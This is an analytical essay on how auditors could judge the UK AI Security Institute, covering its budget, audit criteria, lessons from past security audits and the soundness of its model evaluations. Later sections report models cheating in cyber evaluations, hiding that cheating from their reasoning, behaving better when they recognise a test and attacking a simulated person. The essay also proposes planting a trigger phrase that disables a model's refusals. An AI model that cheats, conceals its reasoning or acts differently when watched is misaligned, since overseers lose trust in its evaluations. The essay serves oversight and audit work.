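The department names the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement for AISI. The report reviews what the most advanced systems can do in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. Publishing a review is an output, although it is closer to the purpose of a body that exists to spread understanding than to that of a fire service, for example. The auditor would still want to know who read it and what they did differently. The same annual report gives a result of that kind for Consult, an AI tool that analyses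 responses to public consultations, which saved 2,418 staff hours on three consultations.

The list of principal risks doesn't help much either. The department had ten at the end of the year, including the sudden closure of a research university and outages of public websites, but none was about harm from advanced AI models. The closest was failing to spot economically important technologies.

There may be better measures that the public has not seen. The department had an unpublished internal delivery plan for 2025–26. In December 2025, after a change of ministers, it replaced the outcomes in that plan and said it was updating its indicators to match. The NAO could ask for the plan. If it contains a proper aim for AISI, the criticism becomes that nobody published the aim, which is less serious than nobody having set one.

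### Reconciling £240 million with £66 million

The annual report gives AISI's budget as £240 million, while AISI's website gives it as £66 million a year. Four years at £66 million is £264 million, so a reader might suspect that £24 million is missing.

It hasn't. The spending plans that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025 show that the figures cover different years:

| Financial year | Planned AISI budget |
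|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million |
| 2027–28 | £60 million |
| 2028–29 | £60 million |
| 2029–30 | £60 million |

The £240 million is the total for the last four years and includes nothing for 2025–26, even though it appears in that year's annual report. The website's £66 million matches the DSIT allocation for 2025–26 only. In June 2026, AISI still described it as funding "per financial year", although the plan for the new financial year was £6 million lower.

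An auditor would then turn to the 9% cut, from £66 million to £60 million. A footnote to the plans describes the funding as enough to maintain current operations, but it is a reduction even before inflation. Perhaps AISI had not spent the full £66 million, or had paid for something it would not need to buy again. Otherwise it would have had to find savings. Actual spending figures would help to settle this, but the plans do not provide them. The department warned that its figures were a guide and might differ from what it eventually spent.

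The auditor would also have to avoid counting money twice, because Civil Service World's *Spending Review* places the £240 million inside a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. But another budget probably pays for most of AISI's priority access to public supercomputers, in which case £60 million understates what AISI's work costs the public.

These plans are already out of date. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, without giving a period. This would add £40 million a year if spread over the three years from April 2027, raising the annual budget to £100 million, but only £20 million a year if spread over six. Any new annual figure would be a guess until the Treasury publishes the period. AISI has also moved to the Cabinet Office since the department wrote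 its plans, so the auditor would check that its funding was transferred too.

### Where criteria can come from

An auditor who finds no usable target has to look for criteria elsewhere. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4043 Audit Criteria* gives some tests for whether criteria are suitable. Each criterion should be relevant, so that it leads to a report that helps readers make decisions. The set should be complete, with nothing missing that could reasonably affect those decisions. Criteria should also be reliable, so that different auditors who apply them get similar results. Ofcom's percentage is reliable but not relevant for AISI.

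Founding documents are an obvious place to begin, because they record what ministers said they were paying for. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), quotes the government's introduction to the AI Safety Summit, held in the month AISI began. The introduction defined safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. An auditor who relies on such documents may hold AISI to an ambition that nobody gave it the means to achieve. They also soon become outdated because the field moves so fast.

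An institute will find it harder to dispute criteria taken from its own claims. AISI's website promises testing before release and "privileged access" to developers' approaches to building models, but The Star reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if the access covers safety plans but not training methods, and an auditor could find out by asking to see what AISI received. However, relying on such claims lets a cautious institute pass easily by promising very little, while an ambitious one fails. Using ministers' claims avoids some of this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament as AI minister, Narayan (2026) argued that government needs to understand the risks for itself and cannot rely solely on the companies. An auditor could therefore check whether AISI reached its conclusions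 from its own evidence.

**Law** usually provides the firmest criteria, but little of it applies here. The MPs' committee points out that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. An auditor who used only legal duties would check AISI's contracts and data protection, and could give a clean report on an institute that had no effect.

**Expert standards**, such as the testing practices published by the international network of institutes, are more useful for judging the quality of evaluations. But AISI belongs to that network, so it may have helped write the standard the auditor would judge it by. Experts also still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough notes, and a standard can make a majority view look like settled knowledge.

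Comparable bodies show what is achievable. If the American institute gets models three weeks before release and AISI gets them three days before, the difference is worth explaining. But neither the American institute nor the EU AI Office is a close match for AISI, because the first also promotes its country's industry and the second has legal powers that AISI lacks. The comparison could also make an average AISI look good if all the institutes are weak in the same way.

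None of these sources is good enough alone. AISI's own claims are probably the best place to start, since they are specific and AISI cannot call them unfair. The auditor can then use the other sources to look for important things that AISI never promised.

### A possible set of criteria

The table applies this to AISI, using illustrative percentages. An auditor would discuss the real ones with AISI and set them before seeing any results, because it is too easy to choose a threshold afterwards that produces the expected answer.

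| Criterion | Where it comes from | Evidence that would meet it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI can show what its money paid for | Published budgets | Records that divide a full year's actual spending between testing, research and grants | Nobody can match more than 5% of spending to an activity |
| AISI tests leading models before release | AISI's website | Dates of request, delivery, testing and release for every leading model that year | Developers released more than one in five before AISI had finished testing |
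| Tests cover the dangers that AISI ranks highest | AISI's research agenda | A dated ranking that AISI wrote before the year's test plan | A top-ranked danger has no test and no recorded reason for leaving it out |
| AISI reaches its own view of each model | Narayan's statement | Test records that support each main conclusion | A main conclusion rests only on what the developer told AISI |
| Developers hear about serious weaknesses in time to act | The auditor | Dated reports to developers, and their replies | AISI had a serious result before release but reported it afterwards |
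| AISI finds out whether developers fixed those weaknesses | GAO's example of aviation inspections | Repeat tests, or developers' repair records | AISI does not know the answer for more than a quarter of them |
| Governments use AISI's findings | AISI's mission | Papers from the time that show a decision before and after AISI's advice | Officials cannot name a decision that the advice informed |
| Ministers have stated what AISI should achieve | The auditor | A written aim, with a way to tell whether AISI has met it | There is no such aim, or any result at all would satisfy it |

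AISI may fail a criterion in this table for reasons outside its control. If the White House asks American developers to hold back their models, for example, AISI may miss its testing target however good its staff are. The auditor should still report the failure and then trace its cause. In this case, the auditor might recommend that ministers negotiate with Washington.

The criterion on repairs gives the auditor the most information for the effort. It requires only a list of reported weaknesses and what happened to each. The auditor can learn a lot from such a list in a week, if AISI keeps one. Without it, AISI cannot know how much of its testing led to repairs.

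The table leaves out a target for total harm from AI because AISI controls too little of that harm, and because an institute under pressure to meet a numerical target may start to put the target ahead of its purpose.

### Whether auditors who write criteria make policy

Two rows in the table come from the auditor, and someone could reasonably object that nobody elected the Comptroller and Auditor General. If his staff decide that AISI should test four out of five leading models before release, AISI may move people from alignment research to testing to pass the next audit, and the audit team would then have made a choice about priorities that belonged to ministers.

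The objection holds for some criteria. How much risk the public should accept is a political question, and the MPs' committee writes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must make such decisions. The committee also identifies a gap in the UK's arrangements, which don't define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. An auditor who filled that gap, for example by declaring a 1% chance of some catastrophe tolerable, would be making policy.

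This objection is much weaker against a criterion such as whether AISI keeps track of reported weaknesses. Every plausible policy for AISI requires such tracking, whether ministers care most about terrorism or about runaway AI agents, and it doesn't require any minister to give up a priority.

Where ministers have set no aim, the auditor can also report that as a finding and leave them to set one. INTOSAI's rules allow this. *GUID 3910* (2025), on the central concepts of performance auditing, describes such auditing as examining whether decisions by the legislature or the executive are well prepared and well carried out. Giving a body £240 million without stating how to recognise success is arguably a flaw in preparation. The finding might read: "The Cabinet Office has not stated what AISI should achieve by 2030, and so cannot tell whether its funding is too high or too low."

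The assumption that public bodies should have measurable aims is itself a policy position, but a very modest one, and Parliament already expects departments to account for results. A stronger criticism is that some worthwhile aims are hard to measure. For example, "warn ministers early about dangerous capabilities" is a good aim with no obvious numerical measure. An auditor should accept it as long as someone could later examine a particular capability and judge whether the warning came early enough.

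The auditor should state in the report who wrote each criterion. Readers who reject the criteria the auditor wrote can then see which findings don't depend on them.

### When the mandate changes

An audit covering AISI's time under both its "Safety" and "Security" names could not use the same criteria throughout. Suppose a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose of a common medicine. The harm is accidental, so it fits the government's 2023 definition of safety, but it is not obviously a security matter. An auditor might ask why AISI had no test for it in 2024, but should be more hesitant to ask the same about 2026.

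Other harms fit both names. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents was an accident for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face. AISI's research areas are also broader than its new name suggests, covering cyber misuse, whether AI systems behave as intended, how they influence people, and how society can become more resilient. The auditor needs the written mandate for each period, because the name alone would give the wrong scope. If AISI dropped a type of test after the change, the auditor should ask whether ministers chose that or staff assumed it was required.

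A move from adviser to regulator would change the criteria much more. At present, if AISI gives a developer clear and timely advice and the developer ignores it, AISI has arguably done its job. If AISI had the power to demand a repair, it would have to explain why it had not done so. Late access to a model would also become AISI's failure if the law let it insist on earlier access. Auditors would also need criteria that are mostly unnecessary for an adviser, such as whether AISI treated similar companies alike, whether its demands were proportionate to the danger, and what they cost developers.

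Parliament may be moving some way in this direction. The government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, reads a new clause in the same bill as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The detailed rules will probably decide how far the powers go, and the bill was not yet law at the end of November. Even a broad power for the government would not make AISI a regulator unless ministers gave AISI the job of using it. An auditor should apply the law as it stood when AISI acted, and so should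 not judge its conduct in 2026 against a power that arrives in 2027.

AISI's role could also change without any new law. It has said that the best practice it develops with companies could later inform formal technical standards, and the prime minister has promised AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If other governments write those standards into their own rules, companies would have to follow what began as AISI's advice. The auditor would need to ask how AISI chose the standards, which developers helped to write them, and whether anyone had tested that they work.

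## How auditors have judged other programmes that guard against rare harms

A year without an attack on an airliner could mean that airport screening works or that nobody attempted an attack. In the five cases below, auditors examined things they could observe, such as the research behind a method or whether a fake bomb got through, and did not try to count the attacks a programme had prevented. The auditors criticised the programme in all five cases, so the cases are a poor guide to how often such programmes fail, but an auditor of an AI institute could borrow methods from them.

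### Checking the science behind behaviour detection

In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began posting officers across the country to look for people who seemed stressed, afraid or deceptive. The officers scored passengers against a list of 94 signs. Passengers with enough points were searched and informally interviewed, and those with more points, or a forged passport, were referred to a police officer. By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on them.

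GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined whether evidence supported TSA's behaviour-detection method and whether the agency had the data to judge its results. It cited four reviews, covering more than 400 studies over 60 years, which found that people correctly spotted deception from behaviour about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. One review found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others.

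TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had a more encouraging result. Its contractor had compared passengers whom officers picked by behaviour with passengers they picked at random, at 43 airports. Behaviour detection was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. The auditors obtained the data and reproduced some of the contractor's analysis. They had no major objections to the calculations but found the comparison unfair.

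The main problem was that passengers picked by behaviour already had enough points for a search, while those picked at random started at or near zero, yet both groups needed the same total to be referred to the police. Suppose a search took 6 points and a police referral took 10. If two passengers behaved identically during the search and each gained 5 points, one who started on 6 would finish on 11 and one who started on 0 would finish on 5. Only the first would meet a police officer and could therefore be arrested.

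The officers also knew which passengers had been flagged as suspicious and which had been picked at random, so they may have searched the suspicious ones more thoroughly. At one airport, they came up with the supposedly random numbers by calling out whatever came to mind.

Even a fair comparison would have measured the wrong outcome. DHS counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or serious illegal items, or if the police arrested them, and a method that finds such passengers may not find terrorists. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for searches and about 8,700 of those to the police, who arrested 365. The recorded reasons included drugs, outstanding warrants and undeclared cash. TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned whether a case had led to terrorists.

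GAO recommended that TSA limit funding for the method until it had valid evidence. DHS refused, so the auditors took the matter to Congress, which in March 2015 withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA later cut the list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. According to GAO, 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for any specific sign, and the other three supported only 8 signs. TSA ended the programme in 2017 and moved about 2,660 screeners into ordinary screening. Officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several factors in the cuts to officer numbers.

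An auditor of AISI could look for the same weaknesses. Like the passenger with drugs, a model that scores well on virology exam questions may be worrying but isn't necessarily the danger the test is meant to detect. The auditor could ask AISI for evidence that people with such a model do better at the relevant laboratory work than people without it, and check whether both groups had the same amount of time and other help.

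The comparison with TSA is unfair to AISI in one respect. Researchers have had 60 years to study human deception, which probably hasn't changed much in that time, whereas a careful study of one AI model may be out of date when its successor arrives a few months later. An auditor could reasonably expect AISI to check, for each new generation of models, that its main tests still predict what they are supposed to, but not to produce hundreds of studies. And while GAO could get the contractor's data through DHS, developers own much of the comparable data on AI models and can refuse to share it.

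### Sending fake bombs through the checkpoint

Research can show that a method ought to work, but not whether tired staff with ageing machines use it properly. In 2015 the DHS inspector general sent undercover investigators through airport checkpoints to test this in practice. The public version of the audit is a short unclassified summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The investigators tested eight airports, according to The Washington Times (2015), and blamed the failures they found on technology, human error and TSA's procedures.

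The inspector general did not disclose the detailed results, so the best-known figure comes from the press. The security news site HSToday reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, in which investigators posing as passengers carried fake explosives and other banned items. If that is right, 70 tests were enough to show that screening was failing badly, but estimating a low failure rate would take many more.

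The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in testimony quoted by the blog emptywheel that his staff had tested the whole checkpoint under real conditions. Testing each part separately could miss failures such as an officer ignoring the alarm from a scanner that works perfectly in a laboratory. According to the blog, testimony from TSA's new head also made clear that the agency had been putting speed ahead of security. This looks like goal displacement, in which an organisation puts its effort into what it measures (here, probably waiting times) instead of the purpose behind the measure.

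The department reacted before the inspector general published anything. Roth said the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary results. TSA's acting director lost his job after the results leaked in June.

Fixing the problem was harder. Investigators repeated the exercise for DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) and again found vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance and their equipment. Roth (2015) had earlier reported no improvement in checked baggage screening between tests in 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million of investment. Auditors need repeat tests like these to find out whether screening has improved. TSA also runs its own covert tests, which GAO (2019) reviewed. According to HSToday, GAO's staff watched 26 of them and concluded that TSA had become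 better at running the tests, but that its new process for dealing with what they revealed had not fully worked.

For AISI, the equivalent of a fake bomb is a planted weakness. The auditor could pay a specialist to alter an open-weight model so that a certain phrase switches off its refusal to write malicious software, then put it among the models AISI's staff are due to test. If the staff miss the weakness, the auditor has reason to doubt other reports in which they found nothing serious.

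Such a test would be difficult to keep secret. Thousands of strangers pass through an airport every day, so one more attracts no attention. But AISI receives leading models from a few companies by arrangement, and a model from an unknown source would look odd. A developer could plant the weakness in its own model, but it would then know about the test and have an interest in the result. The auditor would also have to keep inventing new weaknesses, because testers might routinely check for a once obscure weakness within months.

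### Asking what BioWatch could detect

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that DHS set up in 2003 to give early warning of a biological attack. The first samplers went up within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015 the network had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year. Staff collected the filters by hand and took them to laboratories, which tested them for genetic traces of five dangerous agents. Results took 12 to 36 hours.

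GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) examined how well DHS knew what its existing system, BioWatch, could do, because the department was considering upgrades. BioWatch had raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, but nobody had linked any of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Some of the agents it tests for also occur naturally in parts of the United States. The alarms therefore did not show whether the samplers would detect a real attack.

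DHS officials said BioWatch could detect any attack big enough to make 10,000 people ill. To support that claim, they needed to know the system's limit of detection, which is the lowest concentration of an agent in the air that a sampler and its laboratory will pick up with a stated reliability. They also needed to work out what concentration an attack of that size would produce at the samplers, given the samplers' locations and the wind. If that concentration was below the limit, BioWatch would miss the attack. After 12 years, DHS still had not set the limit that its samplers needed to achieve.

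DHS did have some test results. It could not release anthrax over a city to test a sampler, so the main test of the whole system used killed agents in a chamber. That test covered only four of the five agents and left out the smoke and dust of a real street. Some of DHS's computer models simulated hypothetical networks with every sampler in the best possible place. Others, which DHS used to choose sites, covered just one agent and relied on a test from 2004, although DHS had changed the system since. Officials had never combined this evidence into a single argument.

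GAO recommended that DHS stop pursuing upgrades until it had set performance requirements, tested the system against them, and accounted for all the uncertainties. DHS agreed, but years later GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS had meanwhile abandoned an upgrade in 2018 and a planned replacement in March 2024, after testing and other assessments showed that the replacement's technology was not ready. GAO credited DHS for this under a separate recommendation about better testing. BioWatch continued, and a 2026 grant notice, DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*, offered another $10 million.

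This is roughly the reverse of the behaviour detection case, where DHS rejected the advice and then largely followed it. Two cases prove little, but they are a good reason not to count a recommendation as a success just because the department agreed to it.

A detection limit would make AISI's reassuring results much more useful. If AISI reports that it found no way round a model's safeguards, the safeguards may be strong, or the testing may have been too limited to find one. A stated limit might read: "With two weeks and full access, our testers find at least nine in ten of the failures that a skilled outsider could find in 40 hours." A reader would then know roughly what AISI had ruled out, and that a hostile government might still find other failures in six months.

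The limit would be harder to establish than one for anthrax. A laboratory can dilute a sample by a known amount, but there is no agreed unit for how well hidden a weakness is. The limit would also depend on the developer, because AISI's test is less sensitive if a company gives it three days with a model instead of the two weeks it requested. Each stated limit should therefore include the model version, the date and the access AISI had. DHS got into trouble by using an 11-year-old result for equipment that had changed, and an AI test result could be out of date within months.

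### Grading confidence in a cyber security programme

The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) covered a much broader effort than the previous audits, which concerned particular ways of detecting a threat. It examined whether the Cabinet Office was effectively coordinating a £1.3 billion programme, which supported a national strategy with 12 intended outcomes. One was that large-scale phishing attacks, in which criminals send fake messages to steal information, would no longer work.

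The programme had started badly. The Treasury set its funding in 2015, before the government had written the strategy, and the Cabinet Office never produced an overall business case to work out how much money the programme needed. The programme also lacked a baseline (a record of how things stood at the start), because nobody had properly evaluated the previous £860 million programme. Officials therefore had little evidence to defend their budget when the government wanted money for other security work. The Treasury lent or moved £169 million elsewhere, which was 37% of the programme's funding for its first two years.

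By February 2019, at least 80% of projects were on track for 11 of the 12 objectives. This sounds healthy, but a project can finish on time without achieving much. The Cabinet Office's confidence in the outcomes looked very different:

| Cabinet Office's assessment, February 2019 | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|
| High confidence that the outcome would be met by 2021 | 1 |
| Moderate confidence in the evidence on progress | 4 |
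| Low confidence in the evidence on progress | 6 |
| Excluded for security reasons | 1 |

The National Audit Office could not publish the progress on most of these outcomes because it was secret. It instead published how good the evidence was, which gave Parliament useful information without helping an attacker. It also found that the Cabinet Office was not yet collecting 107 of the 326 planned measures behind the grades.

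One part of the programme did have measured results. The National Cyber Security Centre blocked 54.5 million fake emails in 2017–18, and the UK's share of global phishing fell from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. The first figure is an output, while the second is closer to an outcome. But the UK's share could also have fallen because phishing grew elsewhere, and the centre was still developing a baseline for judging its impact.

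The auditors concluded that it was hard to say whether the programme would provide value for money. They recommended that the Cabinet Office find out which parts had the greatest impact, move resources accordingly, and prepare a costed plan for the period after 2021. They also suggested some shorter programmes, because five years was a long time in cyber security.

The government had promised annual progress reports but published none for the programme's first two years. It published one in May 2019, two months after the audit, and another the following year, the Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016* (2020). The audit may have helped, but a parliamentary committee had already asked for the reports in November 2018.

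The Cabinet Office is now also responsible for AISI, so an auditor has good reason to ask whether anyone wrote a business case before the Treasury announced another £120 million for it. AISI could grade its confidence in much the same way. It might publish that it has high confidence in its tests of hacking ability and low confidence in its tests of whether models behave as intended, while keeping the results private. The auditor would have to check these grades, since an institute that grades its own evidence has an obvious temptation to be generous.

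Some grades would stay low however well AISI worked, because the National Audit Office has no access to developers' records of repairs. By contrast, it could examine the government departments that supplied most of the cyber programme's evidence. Grades would also need to expire, since high confidence in tests of one model should lapse when the developer replaces that model.

### Counting the backlog at NIST

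The most recent case concerns NIST, the parent body of CAISI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised NIST's management of the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. NIST considers the database a key part of the country's cyber security. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* covered the criticism alongside news of NIST's AI work, but the criticism did not concern AI testing.

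The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) examined whether NIST could keep up with new security flaws. It is an evaluation, which follows different standards from a performance audit but does much the same job. NIST's contractors add details to each flaw, such as its severity and the products it affects, so that users know what to fix first. This work almost stopped when a contract lapsed in February 2024. The backlog was about 13,000 flaws that June and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

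NIST had promised to clear its backlog of unprocessed flaws by the end of September 2024. The inspector general's staff calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST had not processed more than 5,000 in any month. Even with every analyst trained and working on nothing else, it could have processed only about 5,300 a month.

The same figures show how far off the promise was. Clearing 13,000 flaws in four months means 3,250 a month, so the calculation must have also allowed for about 2,950 new flaws a month. NIST could have worked out before announcing the date that, even at its theoretical best of 5,300 flaws a month, it would reduce the backlog by about 2,350 a month and finish in mid-November.

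The inspector general's staff also checked 226 flaws that attackers were already using. They decided that NIST should process such flaws within one weekday, and found that it had missed this deadline for 34% of them. NIST could fairly have disputed the deadline, since the staff set it themselves, but it is hard to argue that such flaws should wait in an ordinary queue.

The auditors also tested how consistent the severity ratings were. Three of the office's specialists rated a random sample of flaws. Two of them rated each flaw independently, and the two ratings matched completely for only 8 of 69 flaws. This was a strict test, because different ratings can produce the same final score. The specialists were also not NIST's own analysts, who NIST said train for months and double-check every score. Even so, the result suggests that expert ratings of AI models may be inconsistent too.

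The inspector general recommended six changes, including that NIST write a strategic plan, set a target date for clearing the backlog, and stop duplicating another agency's work. NIST agreed to all six, although its lawyers complained that the draft report ignored some of NIST's legal duties and was unfair in tone. Two weeks after receiving the draft, NIST announced that it would add details only for flaws that met new criteria. NIST had until 25 July to submit a formal action plan, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

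The new policy may well be sensible, but it makes the backlog a less reliable measure. If NIST stops counting the flaws it has chosen not to process, the number will fall without anyone working faster. Auditors who follow up should count the backlog both with and without those flaws.

None of this is evidence about CAISSI, which the inspector general did not examine. But it slightly weakens the case for preferring GAO as CAISSI's auditor, because it shows that an inspector general whom the president can dismiss is still willing to criticise NIST bluntly. Being as blunt about AI might be harder, because the White House takes a much closer interest in AI than in a catalogue of software flaws.

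At AISI, the most useful backlog for an auditor to measure would be the weaknesses that staff have reported to developers but not yet retested. If staff report 20 a month and can retest only 15, the backlog will grow by 60 in a year, and clearing it will require more staff or fewer tests. An auditor could calculate this growth from the dates on which staff reported and retested each weakness.

A short queue at AISI would not always be a good sign. A software flaw stays in NIST's queue until someone deals with it, but an AI model can drop out of AISI's queue when its developer replaces it, even if the new model has the same weakness. The auditor should also count the released models that AISI never received, because they never enter the queue.

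### Keeping up with the models

GAO took 19 months to audit behaviour detection and 22 months to audit BioWatch. The Commerce inspector general took about 10 months to audit the vulnerability database. Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos within six months of announcing the first. An auditor who spent even 10 months on AISI's testing of a single model would therefore probably report on a model that few people still used.

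It makes more sense to examine how AISI works across several models. If its staff failed to retest repairs on four models in a row, the finding would still matter when a fifth came out. The auditor could also publish in stages. Counting the backlog might take a few weeks, and the auditor could publish the count while specialists were still examining the science behind the tests.

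## Testing whether the evaluations are sound and safely run

To find out whether AISI's test results are right, an auditor has to go beyond counting its tests and backlog and apply the ordinary rules of audit evidence to the model evaluations themselves. This is awkward because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may have withdrawn it before the auditor arrives.

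### What good evidence looks like

Suppose AISI tells ministers that a new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The evidence for this claim is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a reasonable outsider. Three failed attempts would not be enough, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time. The evidence is relevant if the test network resembles a well-defended company's, so even a thousand attempts on a toy network would be irrelevant. It is reliable if someone else who ran or marked the same test would get much the same result.

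File review is the cheapest way to check. For an AI agent, the main record is the transcript, a full log of what the model wrote and did. AISI mostly reports pass rates from its pre-release tests, meaning the share of tasks a model solved at least once in several tries. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that pass rates are not enough, because two models with similar rates may behave very differently while attempting the tasks, and the many pieces of software behind a test can have bugs. AISI has released a tool called Transect to help people follow long transcripts. The auditor could use it to find the important passages but should read some transcripts in full, in case the tool has a fault.

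The auditor can also repeat a sample of the evaluations, though the results are unlikely to match exactly. If a model solved a task in 12 of AISI's 20 attempts and 9 of the auditor's 20, chance could easily explain the difference. If it solved the task in only 2 of the auditor's attempts, the difference would need another explanation. If the model is no longer available, a specialist can mark the old transcripts again without seeing the original marks, which checks the marking but not the test itself.

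Outside experts are most useful if they write down their own conclusions from the raw records before seeing AISI's. The auditor can also plant problems and see whether AISI's staff find them.

In July 2026, the international network of institutes completed its first best-practice guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Auditors can use it as a reasonable minimum standard for an institute's evaluations, although AISI may have helped to write it.

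### How much computation the model was allowed

Testers usually stop an AI agent after it has read and written a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and this limit has a large effect on the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete a much longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

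AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the most advanced models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A minister who relied on the older figures would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

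The effect varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found large gains in mathematics and cyber security but much smaller ones on some other tasks. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. They recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. Tests with small budgets are still useful because they show what an attacker with little money could do.

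The auditor should ask for a log of every attempt that records the token limit, the tokens used, and the reason the attempt ended. If 30 of 100 failures happened because the model ran out of tokens, those 30 are not evidence that it lacked the ability. AISI has said it now tests models at several token limits, and the auditor could use the log to check this.

Demanding the largest budget for every task would be wasteful, however. AISI has a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and an auditor who cares about economy should be pleased if staff use it.

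### Cheating and broken tasks

Too small a budget makes a model look weaker than it is, and cheating can make it look stronger. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against the rules, such as searching online for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports attempts to cheat in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI tested five models, and one of them, GPT-5.4, cheated in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

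A model's attempt to cheat doesn't damage a result if someone catches it. AISI's staff read transcripts from all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge they have missed no cheating. This is reassuring, but an auditor should ask how the staff would know. To count cheating, they used another language model as a monitor, and they treat its counts as minimums because it may miss cases. They checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, which is sensible but can't show how well it finds the kinds of cheating that people overlook.

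Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace other checks. When AISI's staff asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

Auditors should ask for a review log that shows who read each transcript, what the monitor flagged, and where a person overruled it. A specialist could then read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed cheating.

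AISI describes a task that its staff had set up wrongly, so that no honest solution existed. If a broken task like this stays in the results, the model's failure looks like a lack of ability. The auditor should ask for a working solution to every task, dated before the first model attempted it, and a list of the scores that staff corrected after finding a fault.

### Models that recognise a test

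A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and there are often plenty of clues that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes, or sealed-off test environments, had identified AISI by name and inferred a human operator's identity, although staff had taken steps to prevent this.

AISI's researchers ran into the problem again in simulations they built to study dangerous behaviour by agents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust their conclusions. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it suspected it was being tested.

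They were open about both points. Even so, leaving out a model can change the headline result, so an auditor should ask what rule staff used and when they adopted it. A rule adopted before the experiment is much more convincing than one adopted afterwards.

The auditor should also ask for results split by whether the model wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose a model mentions a test in 60 of 100 runs and misbehaves in 3 of those, then misbehaves in 10 of the other 40. The overall rate is 13%, but the rate in runs with no mention of a test is 25%, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even that could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

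A model may also make the opposite mistake and decide that real people are part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the person it was about to attack was real and had nothing to do with the test. (The person in these experiments was simulated.) Even with all 16, the model went ahead in every sample, though when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. An auditor could check whether AISI's staff follow this advice.

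### The choice of statistical model

Two analysts can disagree about how certain the same results are. NIST argues in its guidance document AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid if evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing the results.

For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks five times each and succeed in 300 of the 500 attempts, or 60%. An analyst who treats the attempts as 500 independent events will calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. But if the agent solved 60 of the tasks every time and the other 40 never, the repeats added almost no information. To predict how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, the analyst has only 100 independent events. The margin is then about 10 points, giving a range of 50% to 70% instead of 56% to 64%.

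Someone who cares only about those 100 tasks could reasonably report a much smaller margin. But a minister usually wants to know about tasks that were not in the test, and the larger margin is the one that applies to them.

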